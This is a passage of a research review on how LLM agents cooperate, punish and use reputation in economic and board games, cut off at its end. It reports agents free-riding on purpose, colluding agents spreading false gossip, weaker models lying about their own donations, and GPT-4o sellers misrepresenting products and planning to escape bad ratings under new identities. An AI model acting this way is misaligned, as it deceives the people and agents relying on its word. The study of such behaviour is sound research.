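Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2000 and 2002. When people can't punish each other, they begin by contributing about half of their money and then contribute less as the rounds pass, but they keep contributing when punishment is possible. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) draws on these experiments and a 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, and puts people's average contribution in the final round at 3.0 tokens out of 20 without punishment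 and 15.2 with it.

Many people also come to prefer groups that allow punishment. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, participants chose in every round between a group that allowed fines and rewards and one that allowed neither. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these participants moved towards the group with fines and rewards even when they had first preferred the other, and that 92.9% chose it in the final rounds.

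Some people fine those who contribute more than they do. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment and found that it was much more common in some societies than in others. One explanation is revenge, since free riders who have been fined may retaliate against the contributors who probably fined them.

### One round in numbers

In the game that Teo used, each of four players receives 20 tokens. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, and every token spent on punishment removes 3 tokens from its target. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing.

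| | Contributor who punishes | Each other contributor | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before punishment | 24 | 24 | 44 |
| After one contributor spends 4 tokens | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| Next round, if all four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The free rider gains 12 tokens by holding back, and another agent can take away exactly that gain by spending 4 tokens on punishment. The punisher then ends the round with less than anyone else. If the free rider then starts contributing, the punisher earns 8 more tokens in every later round. A single fine that permanently changed the free rider's behaviour would therefore be worth its cost when the continuation probability δ is above one third.

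But the other two contributors also gain 8 tokens a round without paying for the fine, so each of the three is tempted to be a second-order free rider, leaving the others to pay. Self-interested players wouldn't pay to fine anyone in a known last round, so nobody would need to fear a fine. Yet people in these experiments still contribute most of their tokens in that round.

### Fines that didn't raise contributions

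Teo tested six sizes of one language model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Groups of four copies played for ten rounds, with or without a punishment stage. The table covers the versions trained to follow instructions, given neutral prompts. Its last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

| Billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
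|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | |

The punishment stage lowered the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12. Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly did the reverse. In the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, this antisocial pattern was already present in the first round, before anyone could be retaliating for an earlier fine. The 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game.

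The "level-k" in Teo's title refers to a theory about how many steps ahead people reason. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose without strategy, so their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 33.3, a level-2 player expects 33.3 and picks 22.2, and endless reasoning leads to 0. In an early experiment, people's guesses averaged 36.7.

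Teo argues that a language model applies a fixed level of reasoning to each kind of game and doesn't revise it during play. In the public goods game, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the number of rounds was uncertain than when it was fixed, but it almost never contributed less when the prompt announced the final round. Average contributions also rose slightly over the ten rounds at every model size, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

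This is good evidence that the models don't adjust as people do, but level-k theory fits the guessing game better than the public goods game. A player who cares only about its own tokens should contribute nothing, whatever it expects the others to do, so the theory predicts the same contribution at every level from 1 upwards. Teo instead measures depth of reasoning by how closely an agent's contribution follows what it expects the others to give. That is conditional cooperation, which doesn't require many steps of reasoning. The theory also doesn't explain the punishment results, which Teo reports separately.

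### Did the agents know about the fines?

Teo also checked whether the agents took revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, which is close to zero. Teo concludes that these agents don't retaliate.

The published prompts suggest a simpler reason. A language model can use information from an earlier prompt only if the program includes it in the new one. The prompts for choosing a contribution listed past contributions and the agent's own earnings, but didn't mention fines or the punishment stage. The prompt for choosing whom to punish listed only the current round's contributions. If the agents received nothing else, they would have had no information about earlier fines when choosing whom to punish. They also wouldn't have been told that holding back could bring a fine, so the experiment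 couldn't show whether the threat of a fine deters them.

The small declines in contributions are also hard to interpret. Teo repeated the test with four of the models, calling the punishment a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment" while keeping the price the same. In three of the four, the wording changed final contributions by more than the punishment stage had in the main test. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 16.03 tokens, slightly above its result without punishment. Teo attributes the declines to the cost of the sanctions rather than their name, but this test can't show the effect of the price because the price never varied.

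*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found larger declines when small models from several families played almost the same game. Adding punishment significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. The agents did pay to punish, spending a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger drops in contributions (rank correlation −0.84). Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

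Bin Tareaf takes this to mean that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from how people do. That may be right, but a correlation across models can't show that the fines caused the declines, since models that punish often may also differ in other ways.

Many of these groups also had little free riding to deter. Without punishment, people's contributions fall to about 3 tokens out of 20, but four of Bin Tareaf's models still contributed at least 97% of their endowment in the final round. Fines could hardly have raised contributions in those groups, though this doesn't explain why contributions fell in others.

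### Choosing between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in its group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions could also spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other, and they kept any they didn't spend. For each token spent, an agent could either give another member 1 token or reduce that member's total by 3.

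Agents saw anonymous records of the last five rounds, but the program shuffled their labels every round, so they could punish an agent for what it had just contributed but couldn't follow it over time. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
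| People in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in final rounds | 1.66 | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
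| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four models contributed more on average and never free-rode. Llama matched the human average, and its agents chose the group with sanctions almost every time.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded. In this game, a reward moves one token from one agent to another, which leaves the group's total unchanged. Each punishment token takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so the group loses four. But contributors expect rewards in every round, whereas a threat of punishment uses no tokens if it works.

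Punishment can be expensive when it doesn't work. Agents running o3-mini at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which would have earned them about 47.5 tokens each per round if nobody had punished. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

### How o1-mini came to free-ride

Over the 15 rounds, o1-mini's agents left the group that allowed sanctions, and contributions fell towards zero. One agent explained that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing. This was correct for that round, because with all seven agents in the same group, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gives it.

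But the agent had also chosen a group without sanctions. If all seven agents had joined the group with sanctions and contributed fully, each could have earned 52 tokens a round instead of about 40. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' reasons for choosing a group into categories. Among agents whose contributions declined over time, 27% of explanations mentioned keeping things simple and 20% included an explicit plan to free-ride. Among agents that became more cooperative, the figures were 0.4% and 3%. The agents may therefore have avoided sanctions partly because the extra stage was complicated, though a stated reason may not be the real cause.

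The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" is too broad. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly stayed near 10 tokens and rarely free rode. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is the only comparison that changed the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same. The high-effort result comes from a single run with large swings, so it doesn't establish that more reasoning increases cooperation, but it is evidence against the claim that reasoning by itself destroys cooperation.

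Llama's success doesn't prove that sanctions work either. Its agents almost never chose the group without sanctions, so there is no record of what they would have contributed there. They may also have joined the sanctioning group for the tokens. The paper says that members of that group receive 20 tokens to spend on sanctions, and an agent could keep them all by sanctioning no one. The reported payoffs are too high unless both groups received these tokens, but agents that read the rules as the paper states them would have had a reason to join unrelated to enforcement.

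### Promises followed by fines

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a ten-round public goods game with punishment, either in silence or with messages. They tested two multipliers for the pot.

| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
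| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs by almost a third. The higher contributions alone should have raised payoffs by about 11%, to at least 204 tokens. Fines and the cost of imposing them therefore took at least 77 tokens from each agent, over a third of what it had from the pot and its own savings. Measuring only contributions would have made talk and fines look successful. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

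The results look much better with a multiplier of 4.0, but the game is then no longer a social dilemma. With four players, each contributed token returns a full token to the agent that gave it, so an agent loses nothing by contributing. The agents needed only to agree on what to do, and they had little reason to break the agreement.

An agent can punish because a rule tells it to, even when the punishment serves little purpose. One agent fined a player that had contributed 10 tokens when others gave 12 to 15, explaining that an earlier lesson in its prompt had stressed immediate punishment. The explanation did not address whether so small a difference justified a fine.

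### Learning or agreeing on what to punish

Fines can discourage free riding only if agents can work out which behaviour is fined. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning agents might learn this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2021). Each agent could see every sanction the others imposed, and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of. The designers also gave the agents a motive to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they made the group better off. Because the motive was built in, the experiment doesn't show that agents seeking only their own payoff would learn to give up some of it to punish others.

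Language models can also discuss a norm directly. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a shared-resource game in which each agent proposes a short written norm every round and all the agents vote. The program sends every agent the winning text, and the agents use it to decide how much effort to put in and whom to punish. Teo's agents had no shared standard, so a high contributor might have seemed as unusual to them as a low one.

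Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, examined whether agents would write punishment into their own rules. Six agents running GPT-OSS-120B played three kinds of game and could propose and vote on rules every ten turns. In 30 runs, ten of them public goods games, no agent proposed that members pay to punish. One of their rules did set a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but the game had no way to collect it.

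For comparison, the researchers had a program generate and test rules, keeping those that scored well. In the public goods game it found three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, announce this, and spend one token to punish anyone who gives less. If all five other players follow the last rule, an agent that holds back 10 tokens would gain 7.5 but lose 15 to punishment, leaving it worse off. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on the researchers' measure of stability, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own and 0.336 for groups without rules.

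This may be an example of useful punishment, but the fine came with a direct instruction to contribute everything, and the researchers didn't test the two rules separately. Agents that obeyed the instruction would have done just as well without the fine. When each contributed token shrank to 0.75 instead of growing to 1.5, groups that kept contributing under the fixed rules did worse than either of the other kinds of group.

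Niranjani and colleagues think that groups governing themselves are reluctant to punish their own members. Another possible explanation is that an overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent that paid to punish risked falling to last place. The threat of removal also gave each agent a selfish reason to fine others, including full contributors, to make them poorer than itself.

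### Price, group size, prompt or model?

All of these language-model studies with reported outcomes charged one token to remove three, so the price of punishing doesn't explain why their results differ. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tried other prices and penalties with two models, with a single run for each setting. Llama still contributed at least 92% of its tokens when a punishment removed only one token, and when it cost three tokens to remove three. o1-mini's average contribution rose from 5.4 to 6.1 tokens with the smaller penalty and fell to 3.3 with the higher price, changes far too small to close the gap between the two models.

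Group size remains untested as an explanation. Groups ranged from four to seven agents, but none of the studies reports how changing group size alone alters the effect of punishment. A larger group could impose a larger total fine at a small cost to each member, but each member would also have more reason to leave the punishing to others.

Prompts probably affect how agents behave, though not always much. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, o1-mini's free riding dropped from 69% to 46%, while Llama's behaviour hardly changed. The information in the prompt may matter more than its style. An agent can't respond to a threat that its prompt leaves out, and this alone might account for Teo's results.

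The best-supported explanation for whether agents contribute and punish is the choice of model. Under identical rules, Llama contributed more than three times as much as o1-mini, and the models Bin Tareaf tested ranged from never punishing to punishing heavily. It's less clear what makes fines effective, because none of these experiments combines a clearly stated threat, enough free riding to deter, and a comparison with the same group without fines.

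These studies also mostly used small or older models. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark, unlike the Qwen models, defected in the last round of a game with a known end. A model that calculates this way should also work out when a fine outweighs the gain from free riding, and that paying to impose one in the last round brings it nothing.

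## Does a partner's reputation change how AI agents treat it?

In a large market, an agent may never again meet one that harmed it, so any loss for the agent that did the harm has to come from others that have heard about it. Researchers study this indirect reciprocity with the donor game.

### Giving to a stranger

In each round of the donor game, agents pair off at random and one agent in each pair becomes the donor. The donor either refuses or gives up *c* points so that the recipient gains a larger number, *b*. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 3. If agents alternate between the two roles and always give, each gains 2 points every two rounds. But no pair meets twice, so a recipient can't later reward a gift or punish a refusal, and a donor does best by refusing if its choice stays private.

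A public record changes this. Suppose all agents give only to those that have never refused. A donor that gives pays *c* now, then receives *b* and pays *c* by turns for as long as the game lasts. With continuation probability δ, it expects

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)

A donor that refuses saves *c* but receives nothing from then on. It then has no reason to give either, so its expected future payoff is 0. Giving is therefore worthwhile when δ ≥ c/b, or one third in this example. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that above this threshold there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone gives. They prove the same for agents that learn of refusals only from the recipients' public messages. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, as universal defection is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

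### When refusing a defector ruins the refuser's name

The calculation leaves out one difficult case, in which a donor refuses to help a known defector. The simplest rule, image scoring, raises an agent's score whenever the agent gives and lowers it whenever the agent refuses, regardless of the recipient. Other rules also consider the recipient's reputation. The table shows the donor's resulting reputation under four rules, assuming every agent's reputation is either good or bad.

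| Rule | Gives to a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Gives to a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose agent B has refused to give to a good agent, so it has a bad reputation under every rule. Agent A, which has a good reputation, now decides whether to give to B. In the next round, agent C decides whether to give to A, and C gives only to agents with good reputations. A's total payoff over the two rounds depends on the rule C uses to judge A.

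| Rule | A gives to B | A refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Simple standing | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Stern judging | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Shunning | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Under image scoring, A saves 1 point by refusing B but then loses 3 when C refuses A, because C can't tell A from an ordinary defector. Refusing A also damages C's reputation. A would do better to give to B, but if every donor reasons this way, no one punishes B for defecting. Simple standing and stern judging avoid this problem by letting A refuse B and keep its good reputation. Under shunning, A loses its good reputation just for meeting B.

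An agent that always gives is a second-order free rider, because it leaves others to refuse defectors. Image scoring can keep out defectors if donors know a recipient's score with a probability *q* such that *qb* > *c*. But as Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, it can't keep out unconditional givers, and once they are common, defectors can return. Theorists have found eight rules that keep cooperation stable when agents are labelled only good or bad, and all eight allow a good agent to refuse a bad one. But to judge A's refusal of B, C must know B's record as well as A's. Tewolde and colleagues needed this longer chain of records for their stronger proof.

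### How models judge a refusal

Reputation can sustain cooperation among language models only if they notice a partner's bad record, act on it and protect their own reputations. A model can do one of these without the others. In Shi and colleagues' restaurant game, for example, the Llama agent distrusted its GPT partners but still sometimes ordered the cheap meal for their benefit.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested only the first of these abilities. They gave 21 models 43,200 prompts in which one person either helped another or refused. Each prompt also included the model's earlier opinion of the person who needed help. The model then labelled the potential helper good or bad.

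When the recipient was good, nearly all the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient was bad, most still approved of helping, but their verdicts on refusing ranged between image scoring and simple standing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, while in most model families the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. Simple standing and stern judging are both more demanding than the rule people seem to use, according to evidence cited by Tewolde and colleagues.

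Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 simple agents that used these rules, with a benefit five times the cost and occasional errors. When everyone shared the same opinion of each agent, cooperation reached about 96% under rules close to stern judging, 75% under those close to simple standing, 51% under those close to image scoring and 24% under those close to shunning. When agents kept their opinions private, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3's rule, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule still produced a moderate amount.

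The three-agent example helps explain the reversal. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about B will also disagree about whether A was right to refuse B, and then about how C should treat A. Under image scoring, they need to know only that A refused, so their disagreement about B doesn't affect how they judge A. A group with a shared, reliable record can therefore use a stricter rule than one that relies on scattered impressions. The models didn't seem to make this distinction. When Pires and colleagues told several of them to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, they all moved towards image scoring, which did worse than simple standing in the simulation with shared opinions.

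### Ten generations of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop rules like these while playing. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, without being told how many there would be. In each round, half of them were donors. A donor could give up any amount, and its recipient received twice that amount. The donor saw what its recipient had last given, what the receiver of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps, so it could tell whether a small gift had gone to a stingy agent.

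After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models from 2024. Because gifts grow as agents pass them on, the average agent finishes with 10 units if nobody ever gives and 30,720 if every donor always gives everything.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose average wealth rose reliably over the generations. GPT-4o's fell in all five runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation began by giving 62% and gave less to recipients that had given under 24%. A GPT-4o strategy from the same generation began by giving 6% and never gave more than 42%. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

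Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of what they had, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. This is plausible because agents that reciprocate will copy early stinginess as readily as early generosity. But five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three successful runs were also the three most generous.

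When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less in Claude's groups than it did with a longer record, and it didn't grow at all in Gemini's. The longer record may have helped agents recognise a justified refusal, or it may just have shown them how generous the group was, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Only the richest half of the agents survived, and every gift made a rival richer, so agents also had a reason to be stingy that the ordinary donor game lacks.

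In another version, a donor could spend some of its units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Average wealth rose in Claude's groups, fell sharply in Gemini's and changed little in GPT-4o's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, which helps explain their losses. Claude agents punished in 0.06%, or about four of the 7,200 encounters in five runs of ten generations, with two games per generation. Claude's gain therefore can't have come from punishing many defectors. The threat alone may have made agents more generous, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the gain may also be due to chance.

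### Passing on a judgement

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record. In the gossip study by Zhu and colleagues, published in February 2026, agents had to rely on one another's reports. Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then sent the whole group a message about it in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read all earlier messages and consult their own experience before choosing. Zhu and colleagues prompted every agent to pursue its own long-term reward.

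The table shows how often donors gave when the game had no fixed end. The comparison groups played the same game without messages. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
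| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased giving in every model, although the results for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini varied widely between runs. The effect is striking given that reputation worked less well than repetition in Tewolde and colleagues' tests. However, the reported scores imply that each agent was a donor only four times, so we don't know whether the cooperation would have lasted in longer games.

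Donors may have given more to protect their reputations, or because the gossip channel suggested that the group expected generosity. Zhu and colleagues' games with a known last round help separate these explanations, because under backward induction a good reputation has no value even in the first round. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to give in those games even with gossip, so a suggestion that generosity was expected wasn't enough to make them give. Some of the chat models kept giving, which suggests that concern for future payoffs doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

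Zhu and colleagues also varied the weight on future rewards. Agents generally gave more as that weight rose, especially reasoning models. They conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives rather than less cooperative, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues claim that such models become free riders. The two DeepSeek results are the only comparison of one model with and without extended thinking. They differ by 6 percentage points with gossip, so the choice of model mattered more than extended thinking in this game.

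In their messages, the models usually praised donors that gave. After a refusal, reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while chat models tended to comment neutrally. Other agents can still learn what happened from a neutral comment, but they have to decide for themselves whether the donor deserves a penalty.

Tone and wording also affected giving in another test, where agents could send only a 1 or a 0. Giving dropped sharply when nobody had told the agents which number meant approval. Even when they had been told, several models gave less than they had with full messages.

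### What false gossip does

A dishonest agent can say nothing about its own conduct, lie about it, or lie about other agents' conduct. Zhu and colleagues tested all three. They first added an agent that always refused to give and never sent messages. The other agents gave to it less and less often as its refusals accumulated and its victims reported them.

The researchers then added two colluding agents that always refused, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders.

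An agent can catch some of these lies even though it never meets the same partner twice. If A gives to B and B then announces that A refused, A knows that B lied and can discount what B reports about others. C has only their conflicting accounts to go on, unless B has also cheated C. Two liars in a mostly honest group are therefore much less dangerous than a dishonest majority would be. Zhu and colleagues didn't report a test with such a majority.

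In another version, donors could also report their own actions. The stronger reasoning models mostly gave and reported truthfully. Weaker models sometimes refused to give and then claimed they had, to protect their reputations. This worked poorly because the recipient could contradict them, and it lowered their earnings in the long run.

### Reputations carried from one game to the next

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five agents running GPT-5.1 play 50 games in a row of *The Resistance: Avalon*, a board game about hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions, and two evil players, who know each other's identity, try to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission, all the players vote on it, and evil players on the team can secretly make the mission fail. After each game, the program revealed all the roles,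 and each agent wrote notes about the others to use in later games.

The agents used these notes, referring to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. They described a player differently depending on the player's role, calling Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was good and once after games in which she was evil. Ellawela also found that the two players with the most favourable descriptions in the first 20 games appeared on approved teams 150 times in the next 30, compared with 103 times for the two with the fewest, a difference of 46%. The difference was still 38% after excluding cases where leaders chose themselves.

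A good reputation may not have caused that difference. The program assigned roles at random in every game, so a player's past loyalty gave no information about its current loyalty. The players' names and the order of discussion also stayed fixed, so agents might have favoured some players because of their name or their place in the order. The same count from games without memory would rule this out, but Ellawela does not report one.

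If the agents did choose partners for their past loyalty, they relied on a record that couldn't help them. Some of them recognised this, including one in game 35 who warned that relying on earlier games would be a trap if a trusted player had become evil. Notes on how a player behaves when lying could be more useful. In 120 other games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 with memory and 48 of 60 without it. The difference is as expected if memory helps the good side, but it could easily be chance.

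The evil players also built up trust within a game to exploit it later. They let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, and in none of the 6 played at low effort. They did so 27 times in 76 other five-player games at low effort, so the real gap is probably smaller than in the first comparison. An agent that can protect its reputation this way isn't necessarily trustworthy, because it may be waiting for a larger payoff.

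### Starting again under a new name

Reputation deters an agent from defecting only if a bad reputation stays with it. Suppose an agent in the donor game, where the donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 3, can refuse to give and then return under a new name. If others treat unknown agents as good, it can refuse every time it is the donor and still collect 3 points every time it is the recipient. If others give nothing to a newcomer until it has given once, an agent that refuses and changes its name saves 1 point but loses the next gift of 3. That removes the incentive to refuse and change names, but honest newcomers also lose a gift.

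Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse this problem in a market where agents with better and longer records attract more business. In simplified form, cheating and starting again is profitable when

amount taken + value of a fresh start > value of carrying on honestly + cost of returning + any deposit lost

A better reputation makes staying honest more valuable to an agent, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money that it could take. A good record can therefore discourage cheating or make it more tempting, depending on which effect is larger. Requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats helps deter cheating, but also makes honest business more expensive. These results come from a theoretical model, which identifies when an agent would gain by changing its name but doesn't show that agents actually do it.

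Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o. Sellers could advertise a cheap product as a good one, and buyers rated them afterwards. When questioned before they acted, 63.4% of sellers showed an intention to discard a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. All of them planned to exploit the end of the market, when ratings would no longer matter. These figures measure stated plans, not how often sellers carried them out.

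With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented about 46 of 357 sales. When they could also back a claim with a deposit that they lost if it proved false, the number fell to 14 of 462. But this comparison was not a fair test of ratings, because buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, so a seller with terrible ratings lost no business. A seller could make $54 a round by passing off nine cheap products as good ones, and only $16 by honestly selling four good ones. Given those incentives, GPT-4o sellers were honest surprisingly often.

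### Many names at once

An agent can also pose as several agents at once, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a Sybil attack. It might use three identities to report good dealings with a fourth, which it also controls.

Coordinated reviewing already appears to be common in ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can register an AI agent or review one on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registry's records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts had received their first money from the same source.

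| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

One service might fund many unrelated users, so a shared source of money doesn't prove fraud. The records also don't show whether a language model or a person decided to post a review. On each of the three blockchains, at most 15% of registered agents had both a valid registration file and a working service. The figures are therefore better evidence of the registry's weaknesses than of how AI agents behave.

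Even an agent that was good at noticing bad records and acting on them would still be misled because of those weaknesses. In Zhu and colleagues' game, each message came from a recipient that had met the donor, and a liar could send only as many reports as it had encounters. The registry blocks owners and operators from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another account. A single perfect score from such an account was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90.

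## What happened to agents that broke agreements in Diplomacy?

In the board game Diplomacy, every move becomes public at the end of the turn, so players can see whether a partner kept its word without relying on reviews or gossip. They can also retaliate against that partner in particular, which the diners in *When Agents Lie* could not do. The game is therefore useful for studying deviators, agents that accept agreements and may then break them. In the main experiment of this kind, deviators won far more often than honest agents when nobody retaliated. When most of the other players retaliated, agents that cheated at every opportunity won less often than the honest ones.

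### The rules in brief

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a great power in Europe before the First World War. The map divides Europe into provinces, some of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three units (armies or fleets), except Russia, which has four. A player wins by holding 18 supply centres, and the surviving players can also agree to a draw. At the end of each game year, players add or remove units to match the number of supply centres they hold, so a player who loses centres also loses units. A player with no units left is out of the game.

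On each turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders together. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. All units are equally strong and there are no dice, so support decides most fights. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, give an example in which a Red unit in Burgundy and a Blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. If a second Red unit in Picardy supports the move from Burgundy, Red takes Paris with a strength of two against one. Blue could cancel that support by attacking Picardy.

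A unit can also support a unit that belongs to another player, which gives players a reason to negotiate. For example, a player with one army beside Paris can take the city if a neighbour supports the attack. A player can also move an army away from a border if the neighbour promises not to cross. In the standard game, players talk privately before each set of moves and may promise anything. The rules don't enforce these promises, so a player who relies on one may lose an undefended supply centre to a former ally.

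### Agents that had no chance to cheat

Researchers have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s, but some competitions made betrayal impossible. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes an entry in the Diplomacy league of a 2017 automated negotiation competition. Agents could agree on particular orders, such as France supporting a move from Vienna to Galicia in spring 1903, or agree to keep out of certain provinces. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of their agents. A standard program chose every agent's moves and always carried out the deals.

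Agent Madoff therefore couldn't break its promises, and neither could any other agent. It kept a running score for each rival, adding 5 points when that rival supported it and subtracting 10 when the rival took one of its provinces. It was more likely to help rivals with higher scores. This is a form of direct reciprocity, but it responds to attacks rather than broken promises.

### How the later agents reached agreements

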